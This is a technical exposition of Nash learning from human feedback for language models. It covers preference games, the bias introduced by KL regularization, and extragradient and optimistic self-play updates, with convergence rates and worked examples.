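# Extragradient and Optimistic Updates for Nash Learning from Human Feedback

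## The preference game and its Nash policy

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons in which a judge, human or automated, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual approach, uses such data to fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. NLHF instead sets up a game without scores, in which two players each propose a response and the judge's pick wins. It looks for a strategy that no opponent beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to language models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces the game to 2015 work on dueling bandits, the study of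 learning from pairwise comparisons alone, where the solution is called a von Neumann winner.

Self-play, the obvious method for finding the Nash policy, uses the current model as its own opponent. It can cycle around the Nash policy without ever converging. Extragradient and optimistic updates, two techniques from optimization theory, make it converge. They improve on two older remedies, averaging and penalties, whose drawbacks become clear once the game is written out formally.

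### The preference matrix

Fix a prompt and a finite set of possible responses. For two responses y and y′, let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers y. Then P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, and a response compared with itself gets 1/2. These probabilities form the preference matrix P. Some papers, such as *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2025), subtract 1/2 from every entry. This makes the matrix skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping y and y′ flips the sign of the entry. In this section, P contains the original probabilities, without the subtraction.

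A policy π is a probability distribution over responses. A language model is a policy with a separate distribution for each prompt. The vector Pπ lists each response's win rate against a random draw from π, and πᵀPπ′ is the win rate of policy π against policy π′.

A reward model restricts what P can look like. The standard choice, the Bradley–Terry model, sets P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Scores are numbers on a line, so if most judges prefer y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃, the model forces a majority for y₁ over y₃. Psychologists have long disputed whether individual people violate this rule. A pooled population can violate it even when nobody in it does. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one judge ranks the responses y₃, y₁, y₂, another y₂, y₃, y₁, and another y₁, y₂, y₃. Each is perfectly consistent, yet the pooled matrix is a cycle:

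| Win rate of | against y₁ | against y₂ | against y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Without cycles, much of the case for the game disappears, so it matters how often they occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring exact ties, some score agrees with every majority verdict if and only if the responses contain no cycle. It then considers at least three judges who each draw a ranking at random from a distribution that favours some responses over others by a bounded factor (the Luce model). Under that assumption, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result depends heavily on the assumption. Because the spread in quality is bounded, a long list must contain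 near-equals, and a cycle among any three of them satisfies the theorem, whether or not it matters to anyone.

Cyclic preferences appear milder in real votes. On an early data set from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beats every other selected model by majority, although the models as a whole do not fall into a consistent order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines 57,477 Arena battles between 64 models and statistically rejects every possible scalar score. The evidence is the total amount of cyclic disagreement, although no single cycle stands out. Both analyses compare models across many prompts, whereas the preference game concerns responses to one prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about it. A score seems to lose some information,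 but nobody seems to have shown how large the cyclic part is for individual prompts.

### The Nash policy and the duality gap

A Nash policy is one that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a Nash policy exists. Because the two players have identical roles, the value of the game is 1/2, so a Nash policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy.

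A Nash policy sometimes plays a single response every time. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, this happens exactly when one response beats each of the others by majority (a Condorcet winner), and that no other Nash policy then exists. This holds even if the other responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle, but y₄ beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the Nash policy always plays y₄. When no response beats all the others, a Nash policy has to randomize. In the example above with three judges, it plays each response a third of the time.

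Munos and colleagues consider this randomizing a benefit. They describe a population of three groups of about equal size whose pooled preferences form a similar cycle. A policy that maximizes a fitted reward puts all its probability on one response if one group is slightly smaller than the others, and on a different response if that group is slightly larger. The Nash policy shifts only a little. With group shares of 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8%, its probabilities are those same three numbers. This stability is an advantage when the data are a sample of people. It is less clear that it makes the policy better aligned, since each user still gets one response, and in an even cycle every response has a rival that two thirds of the comparisons favour.

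To measure how far a policy is from the solution, most of this literature uses the duality gap, which is the best win rate any opponent gets against the policy minus the policy's own worst win rate:

DualGap(π) = max_π′ P(π′ ≻ π) − min_π″ P(π ≻ π″) = 2 · (max_y (Pπ)_y − 1/2).

The second form holds because the strongest opponent can always be a single response and the policy loses whatever that opponent gains. The gap is never negative and equals zero exactly when the policy is a Nash policy. In the table, a policy that always answers y₁ loses to y₃ two thirds of the time, so its gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A gap of 0.02 means that no response beats the policy more than 51% of the time.

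### Self-play written in logits

Neural networks produce probabilities through a softmax, so the algorithms are easiest to follow with softmax policies. A tabular softmax policy has one parameter, the logit θ_y, for each response y, and plays y with probability exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_y′). Adding the same constant to all logits does not change the policy. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, but most of the proofs are for the tabular case.

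Mirror descent self-play changes the policy as follows in round t:

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + η P π⁽ᵗ⁾.

Each response's logit rises by the step size η times its win rate against the current policy, so responses that beat the current policy gain probability relative to those that lose to it. Equivalently, the next policy maximizes η times its win rate against the current policy, minus its KL divergence from the current policy. The KL divergence KL(π‖π′) is the average of log(π(y)/π′(y)) over responses y drawn from π, and measures how far π is from π′. Subtracting 1/2 from P shifts all the logits equally, so both conventions for the matrix give the same update.

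### The penalty and the bias it brings

In practice NLHF methods usually add a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, typically the model before preference training. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: a learned preference model is most accurate on responses like those it was trained on, and a developer may want to stay near a policy already thought safe. The payoff in the regularized game is

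P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the original may have many.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the equilibrium as an equation in the logits. Against a fixed opponent π′, the best a player can do is to take the reference policy and multiply each response's probability by exp((Pπ′)_y/β), then renormalize. In logits that is θ_ref + Pπ′/β. At equilibrium the policy is the best response to itself, so

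θ = θ_ref + P π_θ / β.

Mirror descent self-play in the regularized game takes the form

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − ηβ) θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + ηβ θ_ref + η P π⁽ᵗ⁾,

and a policy that this update leaves unchanged satisfies the equation above. The factor 1 − ηβ shrinks the memory of earlier rounds, which damps the circling. But the policy at the fixed point is in general not a Nash policy of the game one started with.

Two responses are enough to see this. Suppose judges prefer a to b with probability 0.6, and the reference plays each half the time. The Nash policy always plays a. Whatever the opponent does, the win rate of a exceeds that of b by exactly 0.1, so at the regularized equilibrium the logit of a exceeds that of b by 0.1/β, and the policy plays a with probability σ(0.1/β). At β = 0.1 this is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. An opponent who always plays a then wins 52.7% of the time, and the duality gap in the original game is about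 0.054. Chen and colleagues describe such an error as unavoidable for regularized methods. Here it can be called the regularization bias. It depends strongly on β:

| β | Probability of a at the regularized equilibrium | Duality gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.054 |
| 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.024 |
| 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.001 |

The bias also depends on the reference. If β stays at 0.1 but the reference plays *a* only 1% of the time, the equilibrium plays *a* with probability 0.027, and the gap is 0.195, almost the largest this game allows. In the three-judge cycle, a uniform reference is already the Nash policy, so the bias is zero for every β.

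The definition of equilibrium gives a general bound on the bias. Neither player can gain by deviating in the regularized game, so an opponent who switches to a single response y beats the regularized equilibrium with probability at most 1/2 + β log(1/π_ref(y)). The bias is therefore small if the reference gives good responses reasonable probability, but it can be large if the reference hardly ever produces the best response. The condition for a small bias is hard for a language model to meet, because any particular long text has a tiny probability.

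The regularized game has its own duality gap, which includes the penalties in the payoffs. This gap is zero at the regularized equilibrium, even in the example where the original game's gap is 0.054. Interpreting a convergence claim therefore requires knowing which gap it refers to.

### Last iterate and average iterate

Without a penalty, mirror descent self-play has a guarantee only for the average iterate, which is the uniform mixture of all policies in the run. In a cyclic game, each policy may strongly favor one response and be easy to beat, while these biases cancel out in the average. The last iterate, which is the policy at the end of training, can stay far from equilibrium throughout the run.

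For a small matrix game the difference hardly matters, since averaging a few probability vectors is easy. But playing a mixture of language models means sampling each response from a randomly chosen past checkpoint, so every checkpoint has to be kept. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of rounds the averaged policy needs to reach a duality gap of δ grows like 1/δ². Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 would take about 10,000 rounds. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 16 gigabytes, so the full mixture would take up 160 terabytes, and computing the probability it assigns to a given text would mean running all 10,000 models.

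Averaging the parameters instead yields one model, but its probabilities generally differ from the average of the individual models' probabilities. Munos and colleagues tried using a moving average of past parameters as the opponent, and describe it as a first-order approximation to the mixture. A last-iterate guarantee avoids the problem because it applies directly to the final trained model.

### Nash-MD and INPO

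Several algorithms, Nash-MD and INPO among them, had such a guarantee for the regularized game before the look-ahead methods arrived. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. At each round it forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with logits (1 − ηβ)θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + ηβθ_ref, and takes a mirror descent step from that mixture while also playing against it. The mixture is a single policy that needs no record of earlier rounds. Writing π*_β for the regularized equilibrium, they prove

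KL(π*_β‖π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β‖π⁽ᵗ⁾) + 2η².

The first term on the right shrinks the distance to equilibrium, and each step adds an error of 2η². With a constant step size, the distance falls quickly and then stalls at a bound of about 2η/β. The step size has to shrink over time for the distance to keep falling. With η = 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), which gives the O(1/T) rate.

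*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents INPO, which keeps the current policy as the opponent and so runs the plain regularized self-play update. INPO is practical because each round fits the next policy directly to a batch of comparisons between the current model's own responses, without estimating every response's win rate. The last iterate again approaches the regularized equilibrium at rate O(1/T), but the proof assumes that the log-ratio between each policy in the run and the reference stays below a fixed bound B for every response. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption and that it is not straightforward to guarantee. The objection has some force because the convergence bound depends on B, and the log-ratio becomes large when a policy gives a response almost no probability.

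Neither result covers the original game, and getting closer to it by reducing β takes many more rounds. To bring the KL divergence down to 0.01, the Nash-MD bound requires about 80,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and about 8 million at β = 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and actual runs may do much better, but the bound has an inherent tradeoff because the penalty that makes the last iterate converge also moves the point it converges to. Can the final policy itself, with no stored mixture, approach the Nash policy of the original game?

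## How a look-ahead step turns cycling into convergence

The final policy of a self-play run can approach the Nash policy of the original game if each update uses each response's win rate against an estimate of the next policy, rather than against the current policy as in plain self-play. The two classical look-ahead methods are the extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, and the optimistic update, which Popov published in 1980. Both come from the study of variational inequalities, a general form of equilibrium problem.

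### The preference game as a variational inequality

A variational inequality consists of a convex set Z and an operator F, which assigns a vector to every point of Z. A solution is a point z* with

⟨F(z*), z* − z⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in Z,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product. If F is the gradient of a convex loss, the condition says that no move within Z lowers the loss. In a two-player game, F stacks the gradients of the players' separate losses, and at a solution neither player gains by moving alone.

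Let A be the preference matrix with 1/2 subtracted from every entry. Then A is skew-symmetric, and (Aπ)_y is response y's win rate against π minus 1/2. For players with policies π and π′, the operator is F(π, π′) = (−Aπ′, −Aπ). Two players who start from the same policy and follow the same rule stay identical, so self-play only needs to track one policy, with operator F(π) = −Aπ. Since A is skew-symmetric, πᵀAπ = 0 for every π, and the inequality reduces to πᵀAπ* ≤ 0 for every π. This means no policy beats π* more than half the time, so the solutions are exactly the Nash policies.

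In *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) use a gap to measure how far a point z is from solving the problem. The gap is the largest value of ⟨F(z), z − z′⟩ over points z′ in Z within a fixed distance of z. If that distance is large enough to include every policy, the gap is max_y (Aπ)_y, which is half the duality gap.

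Their theory requires F to be monotone, meaning ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and z′, and L-Lipschitz, meaning that F changes by at most L times the distance moved. A preference game meets the first condition with equality, since the inner product is −dᵀAd = 0, where d = π − π′. If F were strongly monotone, the inner product would be at least μ‖d‖² for some μ > 0, and even simple methods would converge.

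Adding the KL penalty makes the game strongly monotone. The penalty adds β log(π/π_ref) to the operator, up to a constant, and the inner product becomes β[KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π)]. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least β‖d‖₁², where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The strong monotonicity constant is therefore β, so it goes to zero as β does.

The Lipschitz constant L depends on how we measure distance. If we measure changes in the policy by ‖·‖₁ and changes in F by their largest entry in absolute value, then L is at most 1/2 in every preference game, because no entry of A exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. In Euclidean distance, L can grow in proportion to the number of responses. Because a language model has an astronomical number of possible responses, this growth is a good reason to prefer the KL geometry, which goes with ‖·‖₁.

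### Why a plain step moves outwards

Suppose the Nash policy gives every response positive probability. Every response then wins exactly half the time against it, so Aπ* = 0. Leave aside the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative, and take a plain gradient step, z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = z⁽ᵗ⁾ − ηF(z⁽ᵗ⁾). Expanding the square gives

‖z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − z*‖² = ‖z⁽ᵗ⁾ − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z⁽ᵗ⁾), z⁽ᵗ⁾ − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z⁽ᵗ⁾)‖².

In a preference game, the inner product is zero because the gradient is perpendicular to the line from the current point to the solution. Only the squared gradient term remains, which is positive, so the step ends farther from the solution than it began. A smaller η slows this drift but cannot reverse it.

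Mirror descent self-play behaves in the same way, with KL divergence as the distance. Taking logarithms of the update gives

KL(π*‖π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) = KL(π*‖π⁽ᵗ⁾) − η π*ᵀAπ⁽ᵗ⁾ + log Σ_y π⁽ᵗ⁾(y) exp(η(Aπ⁽ᵗ⁾)_y).

The term π*ᵀAπ⁽ᵗ⁾, the margin by which the Nash policy beats the current one, is zero here. The logarithm is nonnegative by Jensen's inequality, and it is zero only if all responses do equally well against the current policy. So the divergence from the Nash policy never falls. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) cites the known result that, in zero-sum games, the plain update eventually diverges to the boundary of the simplex (the set of all probability distributions), where some responses have almost no probability.

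If one response beats all the others by majority, plain self-play converges without a look-ahead step for a small enough η. The Nash policy then has a positive margin over every other policy, and by the same identity, that margin outweighs the logarithm. The look-ahead methods are for games in which the Nash policy has to randomize.

### A step that uses the gradient at its own endpoint

The proximal point method, which goes back to Martinet in 1970, changes only where the step takes its gradient:

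z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = z⁽ᵗ⁾ − ηF(z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾).

Moving the gradient to the left-hand side and expanding as before gives

‖z⁽ᵗ⁾ − z*‖² = ‖z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − z*‖² + 2η⟨F(z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾), z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)‖².

The inner product is nonnegative for any monotone operator, so the squared distance to the solution falls by at least the squared length of the step. The quadratic term that increased this distance in the plain step now reduces it, and this holds for any step size η.

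In logits, the proximal update is θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + ηPπ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾. This is the regularized equilibrium equation, θ = θ_ref + Pπ_θ/β, with the current policy as the reference and β = 1/η. Each step therefore solves a game that penalizes both players for moving away from the current policy. Because the reference moves with the policy, the penalty's effect fades as the policy converges and leaves no lasting bias.

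The next policy appears on both sides of the equation, so every round contains its own equilibrium problem. Tiapkin and colleagues solve that problem approximately with an inner loop for neural policies. Extragradient and the optimistic update replace the inner loop with a single guess at the next policy. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, analyze both as approximations of the proximal point method.

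### Extragradient and Mirror Prox

Extragradient guesses the endpoint by taking a plain step. It evaluates the gradient there, goes back to the starting point and takes the real step with the new gradient:

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹ᐟ²⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + η P π⁽ᵗ⁾

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + η P π⁽ᵗ⁺¹ᐟ²⁾

Trying to solve the proximal equation by substitution helps show why this should work. Substituting π⁽ᵗ⁾ into the right-hand side, as if the policy were not going to move, gives the plain step, and substituting the result of that step instead gives extragradient. Further substitutions are possible, but each requires one more gradient.

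A gradient evaluation here means computing Pπ for one policy π. Extragradient needs two per round, one at the starting point and one at the trial point.

Korpelevich's method uses Euclidean distance and projects each step back onto the feasible set. Nemirovski's Mirror Prox (2004) extends it to other measures of distance, including KL divergence, and the two lines above are Mirror Prox with KL. The trial step and the real step are both mirror descent steps from π⁽ᵗ⁾, but the trial step is taken against the current policy and the real step against the trial policy.

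### The optimistic update

The optimistic update saves one of the two gradients by reusing an old one. Writing a hat over the trial policies and their logits, it takes the form

θ̂⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + η P π̂⁽ᵗ⁾

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + η P π̂⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾

The optimistic method reuses the previous round's gradient for its trial step, so it only needs to compute win rates against the new trial policy. Cai and colleagues count T gradient queries over T rounds for the optimistic method and 2T for extragradient.

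Eliminating θ leaves a single line for the trial policies:

θ̂⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ̂⁽ᵗ⁾ + η (2Pπ̂⁽ᵗ⁾ − Pπ̂⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾).

The bracket equals the latest gradient plus its change since the previous round. It extrapolates the gradient linearly by one round to estimate the gradient at the endpoint, which the proximal method would have used. In KL geometry, the algorithm is called optimistic multiplicative weights. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, describe it as ordinary multiplicative weights with the most recent observation counted twice.

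*Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (2012) lets the learner use any forecast of the next gradient, not just the last gradient. It shows that even with a bad forecast, the learner keeps mirror descent's usual bound on regret, the shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight, up to a constant factor. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, recover Mirror Prox from the same framework. In their view, the optimistic update and Mirror Prox differ only in the forecast, and Mirror Prox computes a fresh gradient for its forecast.

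Game theorists have another reason to prefer the optimistic method. Extragradient requires real players to make a trial move just to test it, and unlike the optimistic method, it does not guarantee low regret. These differences matter less when one developer runs both players on one machine. The choice then depends mainly on how much computation each method needs for gradients.

### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

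Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with certainty, so the off-diagonal entries of A are ±1/2. The Nash policy plays each response a third of the time. Near that policy, if the logits deviate by a small x whose entries sum to zero, the softmax turns this into a deviation of x/3 in the probabilities. The plain update therefore adds (η/3)Ax to x.

On such deviations A has eigenvalues ±i√3/2, so (η/3)A has eigenvalues ±iη√3/6 = ±iη/√12. An imaginary eigenvalue stands for rotation, which is the circling in its simplest form. Write κ = η/√12, which is about 0.231 at η = 0.8. In one round each method multiplies the deviation by a complex number, whose absolute value says whether the deviation grows or shrinks:

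- The plain step multiplies by 1 + iκ, of size √(1 + κ²) ≈ 1.026.
- The proximal step multiplies by 1/(1 − iκ), of size 1/√(1 + κ²) ≈ 0.974. As a series this is 1 + iκ + (iκ)² + …, and the plain step keeps only the first two terms.
- Extragradient keeps three terms, 1 + iκ + (iκ)², of size √(1 − κ² + κ⁴) ≈ 0.974.
- The optimistic update depends on two earlier rounds, so its factor λ solves λ² = (1 + 2iκ)λ − iκ. The larger root has size √((1 + √(1 − 4κ²))/2) ≈ 0.971. The smaller, of size 0.24, stops mattering after a few rounds.

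| Method | New gradients per round | Factor per round | Factor over 50 rounds | Factor over 50 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1.026 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.974 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.971 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The optimistic figure does not account for the first round, which has to be a plain step because there is no earlier gradient to reuse. With that step included, about 0.25 of the original deviation remains after 50 rounds.

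For small κ, extragradient and the optimistic update both reduce the squared deviation by a fraction of about κ² per round. The optimistic update makes clearly more progress per gradient because it computes one gradient each round, while extragradient computes two. But extragradient tolerates larger steps. In this linearized game, it contracts for every η below √12 ≈ 3.46, while the optimistic update contracts only for η below 2.

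The strength of the cycle matters as much as the step size, because κ depends only on their product. In the three-judge cycle, the off-diagonal entries of A are ±1/6, so κ is a third as large. At η = 0.8, extragradient would leave 86% of a deviation after 50 rounds instead of 27%. Plain self-play would also spiral outwards more slowly, with the deviation growing by a factor of 1.16 over the same 50 rounds. If real preference cycles are as mild as the votes between chatbots suggest, look-ahead will make a modest difference per round at a fixed step size, and a larger η would make it more useful.

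These factors hold only for small deviations from uniform. A run that starts far from uniform follows the full nonlinear update and can behave quite differently near the edge of the simplex.

### How fast the last iterate converges in general

Korpelevich and Popov proved that their methods converge, but did not prove how quickly the last iterate converges. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such rate for extragradient on general smooth monotone problems. Its theorem places no constraints on z and requires F and its derivative to be Lipschitz, with constants L and Λ. If the starting point is within distance D of the solution and η is at most the smaller of 1/(30L) and 5/(ΛD), then the duality gap of the last iterate after T rounds is at most 2√2·D²/(η√T). This gap is measured against opponents within distance D of the solution.

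For a preference game the condition on the derivative is harmless, since F is linear and Λ can be as small as one likes. The lack of constraints is a real obstacle, because policies live on a simplex. Cai and colleagues removed it. For any closed convex set, any monotone L-Lipschitz operator and any constant η below 1/L, they show that extragradient satisfies

gap(z⁽ᵀ⁾) ≤ 3D‖z⁽⁰⁾ − z*‖ / (η √(1 − η²L²) √T),

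where D is now the radius in the definition of the gap. The optimistic method has a bound of the same order for η below 1/(2L).

The square root comes from a bound on the squared length of the trial steps. Each extragradient round reduces the squared distance to the solution by at least (1 − η²L²) times the squared length of its trial step. These reductions cannot add up to more than the initial squared distance, so in T rounds at least one trial step must have a squared length of order 1/T, and hence a length of order 1/√T. Since a short trial step means the problem is nearly solved, this proves that some iterate in the run is good, but not that the last one is.

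A guarantee for the last iterate requires a measure of error that never increases. Cai and colleagues found numerically that the gap can increase from one round to the next, so they use the tangent residual, the length of the part of F that the constraints do not block, and prove that it never increases under extragradient. They found the first proof, a polynomial identity of degree 8 in 27 variables, through a computer search for sums of squares, and later found a shorter one. For the optimistic method, the measure needs a correction term, which they found with the same kind of search.

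The bound is very loose for easy games. In rock-paper-scissors, if Euclidean extragradient starts from a policy that always plays rock and uses η = 1/(2L) ≈ 0.577, the bound guarantees a duality gap below 0.01 only after about 1.9 million rounds. The error actually shrinks by roughly 10% per round once the policy is away from the boundary.

The 1/√T rate is the best these methods can guarantee across all monotone problems. Golowich and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for a class of methods that includes extragradient with a constant step size. Adding more look-ahead steps to each round changes only the constant in the rate, not the exponent, and shrinking the step size over time does not help extragradient either.

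The hard cases are games that rotate slowly. Suppose the operator turns deviations at speed ν, so that κ = ην. After T rounds of extragradient, a deviation has shrunk by a factor of about exp(−η²ν²T/2), and the gap is proportional to ν times the deviation. This product starts small when ν is very small and shrinks quickly when ν is large, so it is largest in between, at ν = 1/(η√T), where it is about 0.6/(η√T). For every T, then, some game has a gap of that order. In a single fixed game, however, convergence eventually becomes geometric. Cai and colleagues cite such a result by Wei and colleagues for the optimistic method on matrix games, but its rate depends on a constant of the game that may be exponentially small in the number of responses.

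### Why the average can be faster

The average of the iterates converges faster than the last iterate. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) treats both methods as proximal point steps with an error and proves a 1/T rate for the averaged iterates. Rakhlin and Sridharan had already proved (log T)/T for a version of optimistic mirror descent in matrix games.

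The difference arises because the deviation rotates. Its positions nearly cancel over a full turn, so their sum stays below about 2/(ην) however long the run lasts. Dividing by T bounds the deviation of the average, and multiplying by ν shows that the average's gap is at most about 2/(ηT). This bound does not depend on the rotation speed ν, so slow rotation no longer makes it worse.

For language models, this means storing fewer checkpoints for the mixture. Ignoring constants, look-ahead with averaging takes about 100 rounds to reach a duality gap of 0.01, a hundredth of what plain self-play needs, and the number of stored checkpoints falls in proportion. But the constants may be large. Cai, Luo and colleagues give a rate of order (log d)/T for the average under optimistic multiplicative weights, where d is the number of possible responses. For texts of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000,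 log d is about 5,800.

Other algorithms achieve a rate of 1/T for the last iterate. Anchored versions of extragradient and the optimistic method, which add a shrinking pull towards the starting point, do so with a constant that grows polynomially in d. Cai, Luo and colleagues achieve (log d)/T with a general conversion that turns the average iterates of one algorithm into the last iterates of another. This solves the problem in a matrix game, but it seems to help less for a language model, because the new algorithm's final policy is the old algorithm's average policy, and representing that average was the original difficulty.

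### What changes in KL geometry

Golowich et al. and Cai et al. proved their last-iterate convergence rates in Euclidean geometry. Multiplicative updates to a softmax policy use KL geometry, so the proofs do not transfer directly.

Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, locates the difficulty at the boundary of the simplex. An algorithm that slows down in Euclidean geometry must be close to a solution, but in KL geometry it may just be close to the boundary. Suppose a response has probability 10⁻⁶ but always beats the current policy, so that the duality gap is 1, the largest possible. With η = 0.8, a plain multiplicative step raises its probability by a factor of at most about 1.5, a change of half a millionth, so the policy barely moves despite the large gap. A Euclidean step could shift a large share of the probability to that response.

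Popov's proof does not carry over to KL geometry because the entropy function, from which KL divergence derives, has no finite derivative at the boundary. The proof takes a limit point of the run and checks that the update leaves it unchanged. This shows that the point is a solution in Euclidean geometry but not in KL geometry, where a multiplicative update leaves every policy that always plays one response unchanged, whether or not it is a solution. Orabona notes that a 2017 extension of Popov's proof to general geometries contains this mistake.

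Orabona's June 2026 preprint closes the gap for the optimistic update. It shows that if a response were rarer than it should be near such a limit point, its probability would keep growing by at least a fixed factor per round, and derives a contradiction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied this part of the proof, and Orabona documents the exchange in an appendix. The theorem covers every smooth convex-concave problem on a pair of simplexes, without assuming a unique solution, provided all initial probabilities are positive and η is below 1/(3L).

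With L = 1/2, the condition is η < 2/3, whatever the number of responses. The rock-paper-scissors example still contracts at η = 0.8, which is outside this range, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and no useful rate can hold for all games, since Lazarsfeld and colleagues report that optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly even on two-by-two games. A rate for the final softmax policy therefore has to depend on either a penalty in the objective or properties of the particular game.

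## Extragradient in the penalized game, and how a shrinking penalty removes the bias

With a KL penalty in the objective, extragradient's final softmax policy converges at a guaranteed rate. A small enough penalty also brings that policy's duality gap in the original game below any chosen target. Zhou and colleagues prove both results for preference games, using an algorithm they call Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO).

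### The half step and the full step

For a tabular softmax policy, each round of EGPO consists of two steps:

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹ᐟ²⁾ = (1 − ηβ) θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + ηβ θ_ref + η P π⁽ᵗ⁾

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − ηβ) θ⁽ᵗ⁾ + ηβ θ_ref + η P π⁽ᵗ⁺¹ᐟ²⁾

The half step is one round of mirror descent self-play in the regularized game, and it produces the trial policy for the full step. When β = 0, the two steps together are the extragradient method from the previous section.

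A general two-player game would need two sets of logits, but one set is enough here because P + Pᵀ is a matrix of ones. The second player tries to lower πᵀPπ′, so its logits move along −Pᵀπ, which is Pπ with 1 subtracted from every entry. Subtracting the same constant from every logit does not change the policy, so both players follow the same update rule and one model can represent both.

The look-ahead matters only when the gap between two responses' win rates depends on the opponent. In the earlier example with two responses, the gap is the same against every opponent, so the half step and the full step give the same policy. EGPO then makes the same updates as plain self-play but uses twice the computation.

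### The predictive update behind EGPO

EGPO simplifies an algorithm from *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021). That paper studies zero-sum matrix games in which each player receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy equals log|Y| minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, where |Y| is the number of responses, so the bonus is equivalent to the KL penalty with a uniform reference and β = τ. In EGPO, Zhou and colleagues allow any reference and use the game's symmetry to drop one player.

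Cen and colleagues start from a penalized version of the proximal update, which can't be computed directly because it depends on the unknown next policy. At η = 1/τ, its equation is the equilibrium condition, so one step would reach the regularized equilibrium. For smaller η, the KL distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per round. Their predictive update replaces the next policy with the result of a plain step, and they prove that this prediction is good enough to keep the same factor.

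The predictive update differs slightly from Mirror Prox applied to the regularized game. Mirror Prox would evaluate both the win rates and the penalty's gradient at the trial policy. The predictive update evaluates only the win rates there and applies the factor 1 − ητ to the starting logits in both steps. Cen and colleagues chose this version because it has a simpler closed form and is easier to analyze.

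The two papers differ much more in how large a step they allow:

- Cen and colleagues require η ≤ 1/(τ + 2‖A‖∞), where ‖A‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of the payoff matrix. In a preference game with 1/2 subtracted from P, no entry exceeds 1/2, so any η up to 1/(1 + τ) is allowed.
- Zhou and colleagues require η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1).

At β = 0.01, the first condition allows η = 0.99 for any number of responses. The second allows 0.14 for three responses, 0.048 for ten and 0.0005 for a thousand.

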